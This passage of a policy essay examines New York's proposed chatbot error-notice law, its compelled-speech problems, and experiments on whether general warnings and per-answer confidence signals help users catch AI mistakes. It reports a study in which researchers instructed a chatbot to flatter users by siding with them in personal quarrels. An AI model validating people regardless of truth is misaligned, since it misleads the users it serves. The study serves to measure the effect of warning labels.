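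Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that disclosure helped in some experiments, but argue that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain is defending a long-held position, so this argument deserves some caution.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. Deck and Tracy cite research on laws that make drug companies disclose what they pay doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several classes of drugs, including generic versions. The 2012 federal law hardly changed the average payment, and companies later paid larger sums to fewer doctors.

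If this carries over to AI, it applies to the people at the firm rather than to the chatbot. The advisers in the experiment had a motive to mislead and reacted to the disclosure. A 58% next to a chatbot's answer discloses possible error, not a commission, and a fixed sentence under the text box doesn't make the same model's answers any worse. A manager deciding whether to delay a release might feel that users have already been warned, but the coin-jar studies can't show whether managers think that way.

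The estimators' side of the experiment applies better to AI answers. A user who sees "4 grams (58% likely to be correct)" will probably find it hard to consider the question without starting from 4 grams. A signal that prompts users to check another source should do less harm than one that prompts them to adjust the figure in their heads. Both sides of the experiment would apply to a chatbot that earned money from the products it recommended, but the disclosure needed in that case is about those earnings.

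Ben-Shahar and Schneider also fear that a notice will replace stronger protection. American courts can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract term, but they often ask whether the firm hid it. A firm that printed the term on a form and obtained a signature can answer that it hid nothing. Lawmakers may likewise treat a problem as solved once they have passed a disclosure law. A reply in The Regulatory Review accepts much of this but blames the failure to regulate, and calls disclosure "a fig leaf" for that failure. Both sides therefore agree that a weak notice can crowd out something better, which is a reasonable worry for AI. However, Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect companies to welcome disclosure as the mildest rule available, whereas the technology industry in New York fought even a one-sentence disclosure.

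Their last complaint is that a mandate would spread costs and benefits unevenly. Testing a product costs roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a reliability label would burden a start-up more heavily than Google. New York City dealt with this in its calorie-posting rule by covering only chains of 15 or more restaurants. The uneven benefits are harder to fix. Well-educated people get the most out of disclosures, and someone who isn't comfortable with percentages will gain less from "58%" than from a plain instruction to ask a pharmacist.

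### What business groups said about New York's bill

The New York lobbyists had narrower complaints, some of them good. The Business Council wanted the duty limited to uses with a reasonable risk of harm, and wanted to exempt tools that a company uses only internally. The first request makes sense for an image generator but is hard to carry out for a general-purpose chatbot, because people use the same chatbot for limericks and drug doses, and the firm doesn't know in advance which a user will ask for. The second request looks weaker. An employee who relies on an invented court case can do as much damage as a consumer who does, and the employer's customers may bear the loss.

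Critics found a real flaw in the definitions, which legislators had introduced while trying to be precise. The first draft, which the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025) reproduces, covered any AI system "whose primary function is to generate content". The final text covered "self-supervised" models, which learn by predicting parts of their own training data without human labels. The Business Council pointed out that many systems combine this with other kinds of training. Chatbots generally learn from human ratings as well, so a firm could have argued that the law did not cover its chatbot, even though it was written for chatbots. The council also doubted whether the definition covered systems that retrieve existing documents instead of composing new text.

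The penalty alarmed firms because it grew with the number of users. A product that failed to show the notice to a million New Yorkers could in theory have cost its owner $1 billion, even if no one was harmed. The Business Council asked for a period in which firms could correct honest mistakes without penalty. Such a period would have been easy to add and would have done users little harm. Alston & Bird note that the bill gave individuals no right to sue, which somewhat limited the risk to firms.

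The State Senate's outdated summary may not be the main reason CCIA criticized wording that had already been deleted. Most of CCIA's August 2026 letter repeats, nearly word for word, comments that CCIA (2025) sent to an Assembly committee on 28 May 2025, shortly before the deletion. In one of the few additions, CCIA asked whether an "instance" of violation meant a session, a group of prompts or a single prompt, but by then the text counted violations by user.

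Vanel, the bill's Assembly sponsor, told Campbell that he had worked with the industry to find language "flexible enough to accommodate different types of platforms". Lobbyists then attacked that language as vague. If the bill had fixed the size and position of the notice, they could have called it rigid. Even without those requirements, Hochul called the bill inflexible in her veto message.

### Compelled speech

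Even a well-drafted mandate could be struck down under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. When a law dictates what someone must say, courts usually require it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws meet that standard.

Courts can apply an easier test to commercial disclosure requirements, which the Supreme Court set out in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it offers if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception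 and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

Several appeals courts have since accepted purposes other than preventing deception. The Second Circuit upheld New York City's calorie-posting rule under this test in 2009. The D.C. Circuit struck down graphic cigarette warnings in 2012 as "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion", but Bubb notes that the full court overruled that decision two years later in a case about meat labels.

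The Supreme Court narrowed the easier *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. Unlicensed centres had to state that they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. The Court found this too burdensome even if *Zauderer* applied, since California had not shown that the problem was more than hypothetical and the notice could drown out a centre's own message. But the majority wrote that it did not question "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products".

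Lower courts have since disagreed about how controversial a required disclosure can be. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because the science was in dispute. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld a new set of graphic cigarette warnings. Later that year the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, finding that it forced them to express opinions.

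The closest parallel to the AI bill is another New York law, which requires shops that use personalised pricing to tell customers that an algorithm set the price using their personal data. A federal district court rejected a constitutional challenge to that law, and an appeal was pending in March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

CCIA overstated the law when it told Hochul in a letter that courts allow compulsory warnings only where the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes. *Zauderer* was about a lawyer's fees and involved no science. NetChoice argues that nobody has proved the harm behind New York's mental-health labels for social media. That is a better argument, but it is much weaker against a notice about errors, because nobody seriously disputes that chatbots make mistakes, and some firms already say so on their screens.

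A general notice on a chatbot that people use for facts would therefore probably survive a court challenge, because it is true, describes the firm's own product, and takes up one line. The same notice on a tool for writing fiction or making pictures is more doubtful, because "inaccurate" may mean nothing there and the state would be attaching its message to creative work. Hochul's veto message raised this point. In either case, firms could argue that *Zauderer*, which concerned advertising, does not apply, and a court might decide that a chatbot's answers are fully protected expression and not commercial speech.

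A reliability label would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge if it reported only what somebody had measured. "Answered 88% of 1,000 test questions about medicines correctly" is a fact about a product, like a calorie count. A state-designed grade of "unreliable" includes a judgement about which errors matter, and a firm could reasonably call that controversial. The firm could also object to the choice of test, so a state would want evidence that the questions resemble those users ask.

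The confidence signal looks most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A firm would have to generate a new estimate with every answer, which it might call a compelled opinion. The burden would also be greater than that of any disclosure the Court has approved under *Zauderer*. A legislature could lower the risk by covering only products sold for factual advice, such as health or tax assistants, and by letting each firm choose its own method and present the number as its own estimate.

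## Do people act on a general notice that AI may be wrong?

If a general notice led users who trust a chatbot too much to check its answers, it would give them most of the benefit of a confidence signal. Since 2024, researchers have tested such notices on medical students, crowdworkers, university students and twelve-year-olds. Some notices made people warier, and one or two may have reduced mistakes, but hardly any researchers have measured whether people checked the answers.

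### Doubt, checking and reliance

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin's review of experiments with AI users, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), separates three things that a warning might change. Users may doubt an answer, realising that it could be wrong or needs checking. They may check it against another source, successfully or not. And they may rely on it, letting it affect a decision. Each can happen without the others. Someone who reads a dose of "4 grams" above a warning might feel uneasy but take the tablets anyway, reject the figure without looking it up, or look it up on a website that repeats the mistake.

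Checking matters most for a mandate, because users who only doubt a chatbot's answers still don't know which ones are wrong. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and a warning makes users reject 10 of every 100 answers at random, they will on average reject nine right answers and one wrong one.

The review tabulates 18 studies and classifies all of them as examining reliance, six as examining checking and only two as examining doubt. Three tested a general warning, and the review lists those under reliance alone. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have "the weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures they reviewed. They are more hopeful about telling people where a system tends to fail. In one study they cite, descriptions of an AI system's typical mistakes helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

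Three experiments are a small basis for a verdict on general warnings, and they differ a good deal in what they could have detected.

### ChatGPT's own warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers showed feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. For some students, the feedback carried a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Students could then change their diagnosis, and did so in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it.

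The title claims more than this design can support. Even without the warning, the students relied little on ChatGPT, so the warning had little reliance to reduce, as the researchers acknowledge. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have more than halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. The researchers also deliberately made every case ambiguous, so nobody could tell whether a student who ignored the advice had avoided an error or made one.

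The warning may have made some students think harder without changing their decisions, an effect that the main measure would not detect. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. If the warning had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p = .059).

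The same two-sentence warning worked no better on the general public. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) used a one-sided article, written by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The first experiment divided 603 American adults into six groups of about 100. Most groups read the article, and one of these saw ChatGPT's warning at the end. A control group read about a retired radio host instead. Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

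The warning had no significant effect on agreement with the article's claims or on trust. The agreement data were nearly six times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one. The evidence for no effect on trust was much weaker.

Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI systems produce biased and invented claims. The passage lowered their trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as it did without the passage. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers had become suspicious but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. Their second experiment, with 620 people, fits that explanation. Some participants read a 77-word correction, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and outlined criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence. Adding the passage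 about AI reduced it further, to a level the researchers could not distinguish from that of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

These readers couldn't follow the warning's advice. They read an article, solved a word puzzle for a minute and answered questions. Someone who asks an AI about paracetamol can check the answer against the leaflet in the packet. The study is better evidence about people who are warned and can't check than about people who can.

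Expertise doesn't fully solve that problem either. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but the doctors were still vulnerable to erroneous suggestions in their own field.

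Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that short explanations of how AI works, reminders that it errs and prompts to consider accuracy lower the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Those effects are useful if they hold outside experiments. But they measure doubt rather than action, and the explanations contain much more than the single sentence New York wanted.

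### Warnings that changed behaviour

The best result for a general notice comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), a study of 400 American crowdworkers. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers made the logic advice right half the time. For one group, all advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw the reasoning without the final answer.

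The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice contradicted their first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a general notice | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 63% |

With the notice, people rejected more wrong advice without following less of the right advice, which was not true of either of the other two additions. They followed right advice at 1.62 times the rate of wrong advice with the notice, compared with 1.17 times without it (p = .04).

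That number is too weak a basis for a law. The study made twelve comparisons of this ratio, across three additions and several ways of scoring the tasks, and this was the only significant one. Twelve comparisons would often produce one such result by chance. The participants' final accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups, and on the jars the notice only made people move less towards the advice. Still, Blanchard and colleagues are too harsh when they cite this study as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, because the notice's best result was a change in behaviour.

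The researchers also asked participants not to consult outside sources, even though the notice instructed them to verify the advice. Any improvement therefore came from thinking again.

An earlier classroom study comes closer to ordinary use. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 students in a Canadian university's database course an AI tutor, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, for a bonus-mark assignment. On the first question, students answered alone and could then revise with the tutor's help. The tutor did badly on this question, and students lost an average of 0.10 of a mark out of 1 by revising, while becoming more confident in their answers.

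Students whose AI tutor ended its replies with a caution lost 0.05 of a mark, and the others lost 0.14 (p = .06). The warned students also wrote longer messages to the tutor, 26 words on average against 22, perhaps because they explained their problem more carefully or questioned its replies. This is the most encouraging evidence for a warning with real marks at stake. But it covers one question in one advanced computing class, and the students began with little trust in chatbots. The model also wrote a new caution for each reply, so the wording could vary, unlike that of a fixed line under the text box.

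Several of the students wanted citations or links to course material to make the answers easier to check. One asked for a guarantee that any mistakes "are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

Even when a warning prompts people to seek more information, they may seek it in the wrong place. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a test of algebra software on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. In the software, a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Three times during the lessons, a pop-up told some pupils that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically. The others saw one that only asked them to read the messages carefully.

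The warned pupils requested 1.09 hints per step, against 0.75 for the others, an increase of about 45%. Their error rate and time per step didn't change significantly. The extra hints came from the fox, the same source they had been warned might be wrong. A chatbot user would do the equivalent by typing "are you sure?", which is quick but doesn't provide an independent source. The extra requests did no harm here because the researchers had written all the hints in advance and none contained an error. For the same reason, the study can't show whether the warning would have helped pupils catch an error.

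### When trust falls and influence doesn't

The largest of these experiments tested warnings about flattery rather than factual error. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a fourth saw none. The first group read only that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. The second also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third read both of these statements and a mention of harm to relationships and well-being.

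The basic notice had no detectable effect on any outcome the researchers measured. It is essentially the notice that the American companion chatbot laws require, so the result matters more for those laws than for New York's bill, which was about accuracy.

The two explicit labels lowered ratings of the chatbot's moral trustworthiness by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people judged it slightly less objective. But the labels barely changed how convinced people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

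The labels may still have small effects on those beliefs. The researchers had decided beforehand that a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations would be worth having. They compared each of the two explicit labels with no label on two outcomes, and they could rule out a benefit that large in only one of the four comparisons.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to factual errors, such as a wrong dose. Flattery affects how people see themselves, and a user can't look up who was right in a quarrel with a friend. A user warned about factual errors can at least look up the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the same gap between trust and influence exists for hallucinations.

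Studies of labels that identify a text as AI-written have found a similar gap. In an experiment with 1,601 people, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that policy messages were as persuasive with the label as without it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that readers judged labelled content less accurate but hardly changed their support for the policy it described. Although neither study's label warned of errors, these results and the Spearing and Ibrahim experiments give reason not to treat a fall in reported trust as proof that a notice works.

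### Habituation

Nearly all these experiments lasted minutes or a few lessons, whereas a mandate would show people the same notice for years. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated chatbot use, cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults report using AI daily. Someone who asks a chatbot five questions a day would encounter the notice more than 1,800 times a year. People pay less attention to things they see repeatedly, which is called habituation, and this could easily remove any effect the notice had in the first week.

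Computer-security researchers have studied this problem for longer. Using brain imaging and eye tracking, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that people paid less attention to security warnings they saw repeatedly, though attention fell more slowly when the warnings kept changing their appearance. Field data are more encouraging. Akhawe and Felt found that people heeded many of the warnings in their own web browsers, although the proportion varied widely with the browser and the type of warning.

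A browser warning has two advantages over a line under a chatbot's text box. It blocks the page until the user decides what to do, and it appears only when the browser has detected a problem with that particular site.

The second advantage is probably more important. A warning can change the odds that an answer is right only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and a general notice appears with every answer. If the odds were 9 to 1 that an answer was right before the user read the notice, they are still 9 to 1 afterwards. A newcomer may learn from the notice that chatbots invent things, but someone who has seen it a hundred times has nothing more to learn from it and can reasonably stop reading it.

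Experience, meanwhile, encourages the user to check less. If 10 of a user's first 100 answers are wrong but the user notices only two, the chatbot will seem 98% accurate. That is above the 96.7% at which checking stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example, so the user checks less, notices even fewer errors and grows more confident. Participants in *Tailored to you* rated their chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used, though this may be partly because they learned to use it well.

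Direct evidence on how quickly AI warnings wear off is poor. A newsletter by the designer Kasia Szczesna, *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, mentions a 2026 study in which AI labels had significantly less influence on what people shared on social media after 18 days. It doesn't name the study or give the size of the drop, and the labels marked content as AI-made rather than warning of errors. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that training people to spot fake images made them less willing to share the fakes they recognised, but the effect was gone two weeks later. People were trained only once, so this is evidence of forgetting more than of habituation to a repeated warning.

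*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that people become blind to AI disclaimers or even take them as a sign of honesty. It relies on an exploratory survey of 52 people, most of them with a master's degree, who rated short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. The disclaimer's position didn't significantly affect how much people said it had influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so the question can't have measured what it was meant to. The claim of blindness is based partly on a rating of 3.11 for AI paragraphs with a banner at the top, almost the same as the rating without a disclaimer. Respondents also saw only about ten paragraphs each, in one sitting. A disclaimer could plausibly make a chatbot seem more honest, but that idea needs a much better test.

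Even the researchers with the most favourable results, Bo, Kumar and colleagues and Bo, Wan and Anderson, expect the effect to fade. The first group warns that disclaimers may stop working over time, and the second suggests varying them within the conversation or showing them only when errors are especially likely. Showing them selectively would make them informative again, but the firm would have to estimate when errors are likely, and the disclaimer would then be a crude confidence signal.

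### A trial that measured checking

None of this proves that ordinary users ignore a general notice when they have a search engine open and something at stake. An AI firm could settle the question cheaply with a field trial. It would show the notice to a randomly chosen half of its new users and record what both halves did after each answer for several months. The trial would need new users because most ChatGPT users have already seen its notice many times. Grok, which kept its warning in the terms of service, would be a good place to try it.

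Blanchard and colleagues recommend that field studies measure doubt, attempted checks, successful checks and reliance separately. A firm can observe some of this, such as whether users open a cited source, revise what they have written or ask the chatbot the same question again. It can't observe checks made elsewhere, such as reading the leaflet in a packet of tablets, so it would also need to survey a sample of users. Experts would have to grade some of the answers to establish whether the extra checks caught errors or were made on answers that were already right.

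If users check 5% of answers without a notice and 6% with one, a trial would need only about 8,000 users in each group, counting one answer from each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The most important result is whether the difference lasts into the third month. Even one extra check per 100 answers might justify the notice if those checks fell mostly on wrong answers.

New York's bill would have made such a trial risky to run in the state. The firm could have faced penalties of up to $1,000 per user, or $8 million for a comparison group of 8,000 New Yorkers. If Vanel and the governor's office negotiate a new version in 2027, they could exempt approved trials, or require the notice for half of new users in the first year and extend it to everyone only if it leads people to check answers.

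## Does a confidence signal on each answer help people tell right from wrong?

Unlike a general notice, a confidence signal can appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. It helps users tell the two apart only if it leads them to accept far fewer wrong answers without rejecting nearly as many right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and sometimes adds "I'm not sure about this". The figures in the table are invented.

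| Where the chatbot hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 72 of 90 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 20 points |
| On every answer | 54 of 90 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 20 points |
| Mostly on wrong answers | 68 of 90 (76%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 46 points |

Hedging on every answer prevents two mistakes, but it also makes users reject 18 more right answers. Users have become harder to convince without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at wrong answers would miss this and count the hedging as a success.

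In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that answers beginning "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on the AI when it was wrong, and that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had less effect. However, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) notes that Kim's participants were still less accurate overall with the AI than without it. Researchers have since varied how well the signal identifies errors, which part of the answer it marks and what else the user can consult.

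### Hedges that find the errors and hedges that don't

The clearest test of accuracy is *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), which used recordings in which a person told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place in a pattern. The person couldn't see the AI's board. The researchers showed these conversations to 210 adults in the UK, who decided after each of the AI's messages whether to accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one version of the messages.

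| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

In the third version, the researchers, who knew the right pieces, put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People then separated right from wrong about as well as those who could see the board. No product could copy this, since an AI that could identify its wrong answers could correct them. Still, the result shows that people respond sensibly to accurate hedges.

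In the fourth version, which is closer to what a firm could build, the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, and most of the benefit disappeared. Compared with the version that had descriptions but no hedges, acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49% when the AI hedged on them. Acceptance of wrong moves rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, when the AI failed to hedge, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. The samples were small, and none of the differences between these two versions was statistically significant.

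The signal in the fourth version was also nearly useless for telling right moves from wrong ones. On the moves in this study, the AI's stated confidence had a discrimination score of 0.5, which is no better than chance. About 69% of the moves it hedged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Tao and colleagues found that signals for factual questions can do better, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot's hedges would fail in the same way. But a law that required a signal without setting a standard for its quality could lead to signals as uninformative as this one.

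The simplest change in the table was to have the AI state exactly which piece it had placed, which requires no estimate of uncertainty. Acceptance of wrong moves fell by 21 points, and acceptance of right moves stayed the same. The AI's original messages had often just repeated the instruction, so people had nothing to compare with it.

### What readers miss, and what they can't use

Ordinary chatbot prose gives readers very little of the information available from the model about how reliable an answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked American participants to read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate how likely each was to be right. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while participants, who saw only the text, scored 0.59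 to 0.60. Participants were also much too confident in the answers to multiple-choice questions. All three models are now old, but the gap arises because firms have these probabilities and readers don't see them, which is still usually the case.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the answers. Readers' confidence rose as the opening words changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A firm whose chatbot expressed uncertainty honestly could therefore undo some of the effect by making its explanations longer.

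To estimate the effect of honest hedging, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's own confidence. In that subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This simulation probably understates the benefit, because participants had seen wording that bore no fixed relation to the model's confidence and so had no reason to learn to trust it.

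Better estimates did not lead to better answers, however. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they did no better even in the matched subset. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give someone the knowledge needed to find the right one. Participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those same cases.

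Older research on confidence scores found the same problem. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed an AI's recommendations more often when it was confident but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a similar result and gives another reason for it, which is that users couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were the same.

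These experiments slightly understate how useful the signal can be, because participants had to make a choice, whereas someone who doubts a paracetamol dose can wait and ring a pharmacist.

### What people think "85% confident" means

Even an accurate confidence signal can fail if people misread it. Warren, Eser and colleagues studied this in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), using interviews, a survey and a large experiment. Several of the researchers worked at Meta at the time, so some of the best evidence on a disclosure mandate comes partly from a company that would have to comply with it.

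The researchers interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a medical chat with confidence signals. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already "double-checked", so they "wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

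The last misreading is the dangerous one because it leads people to treat a statement about risk as a reason not to check the answer. A firm could reduce the problem by writing "about 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong" instead of "85% confident", though no display in the experiment used such wording.

The survey of 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly suggests that demand for confidence signals depends on the subject. About 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health, 77% about legal matters and 42% about role-playing and games. About 81% had noticed a false answer in the previous 30 days. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways to check an answer. Most people looked things up online or read the chatbot's sources.

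For the experiment, the researchers recruited 5,151 American adults and showed each of them one screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was right or wrong. One of six displays accompanied it:

- no signal
- a small label reading high or low confidence
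- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence

People rated answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and answers with a low-confidence signal 3.62, which is still well above the middle of the scale. Whether an answer was right made an equally small difference. Across all six displays, right answers scored 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong answer about labetalol recommended five times the correct starting dose and another wrong answer said to water a snake plant every day.

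Warren and colleagues found that an unfamiliar confidence signal does little to sway a first impression, but this doesn't mean that confidence signals hardly work. They gave high and low signals to right and wrong answers alike, so the signal contained no information about accuracy and participants lost nothing by ignoring it. They also measured impressions of a single screenshot, and participants had no decision to make and no way to look anything up. They did not test how people would use an accurate signal after a month with it.

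After participants gave these ratings, the researchers told them whether the answer was right. The choice of display then no longer made a detectable difference to trust. This isn't evidence against the displays either, because people who already know whether an answer is right don't need an estimate.

The change in trust at that point is more useful for designers. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to confident errors, which they think people judge harshly because the signal had raised their expectations. Part of the difference may be because people who saw the high signal had more trust to lose. Still, the researchers' explanation fits the interviews, in which people found a right answer with a low-confidence signal confusing but tolerable.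 One person said of a confident wrong answer, "I'll be very mad", and said they would probably stop using AI.

The researchers suggest erring on the side of low confidence for this reason. That would protect trust, but it would also make people doubt correct answers more often, a drawback the experiment didn't measure.

People's stated preferences were a poor guide to design. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but in the experiment people trusted the chatbot least when it showed a percentage and most when it showed a plain label. The difference was small, and lower trust may be good if people trust the chatbot too much.

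### Marking part of an answer

A single confidence figure for a long answer doesn't show the reader which part is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed signals would help. They gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or use a search panel. One group saw no confidence signal, and another saw one figure for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure. The fourth saw red shading on the words with the lowest confidence.

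| Signal | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One figure for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A figure for each claim and argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No signal improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. Word shading raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, with about the same increase for right and wrong answers. In Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment with logic questions, highlighting uncertain words instead made people follow less of both the right and the wrong advice. Marking words did little in either experiment to help people tell right from wrong.

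A likely reason is that word probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording. A model can split probability between "typically" and "usually" while assigning a high probability to a wrong dose. Readers may also assume that someone has approved a page with little red on it.

People who saw the diagram searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people with no signal. Villavicencio and colleagues treat this as a worrying loss of independent checking. But the diagram group searched more often when the answer was wrong, on about 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. If this pattern held up, users would save time on right answers and still check wrong ones about as often as before, which is the purpose of a confidence signal. However, the diagram group also clicked on fewer of the links in both right and wrong answers, and its final accuracy was no better. With 48 people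 in each group, the results justify a larger trial but not a firm conclusion.

The study also can't separate the effect of how finely the answer was marked from the effect of how the signal was produced, because the model itself stated the figure for the whole answer, while the shading came from word probabilities. The researchers wanted to test signals as they are, which they note is often overconfident, so they did not pick answers for which the signals worked well. The study is therefore a fair test of what a firm could easily have added to an older model, but it doesn't show much about what a good signal would do.

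Shopping may suit highlighting better. A product search depends on a few separate facts, such as a size or a price, and a shopper can look up a doubtful one in seconds. Without help, though, people tend not to check. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where they often went wrong. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers about research papers, cites a laboratory study in which highlighting by confidence helped users catch errors. But it summarizes the wider research as showing that marking uncertain words can reduce overreliance, yet often slows people down and doesn't reliably help them accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

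### Practice, habit and the user's own character

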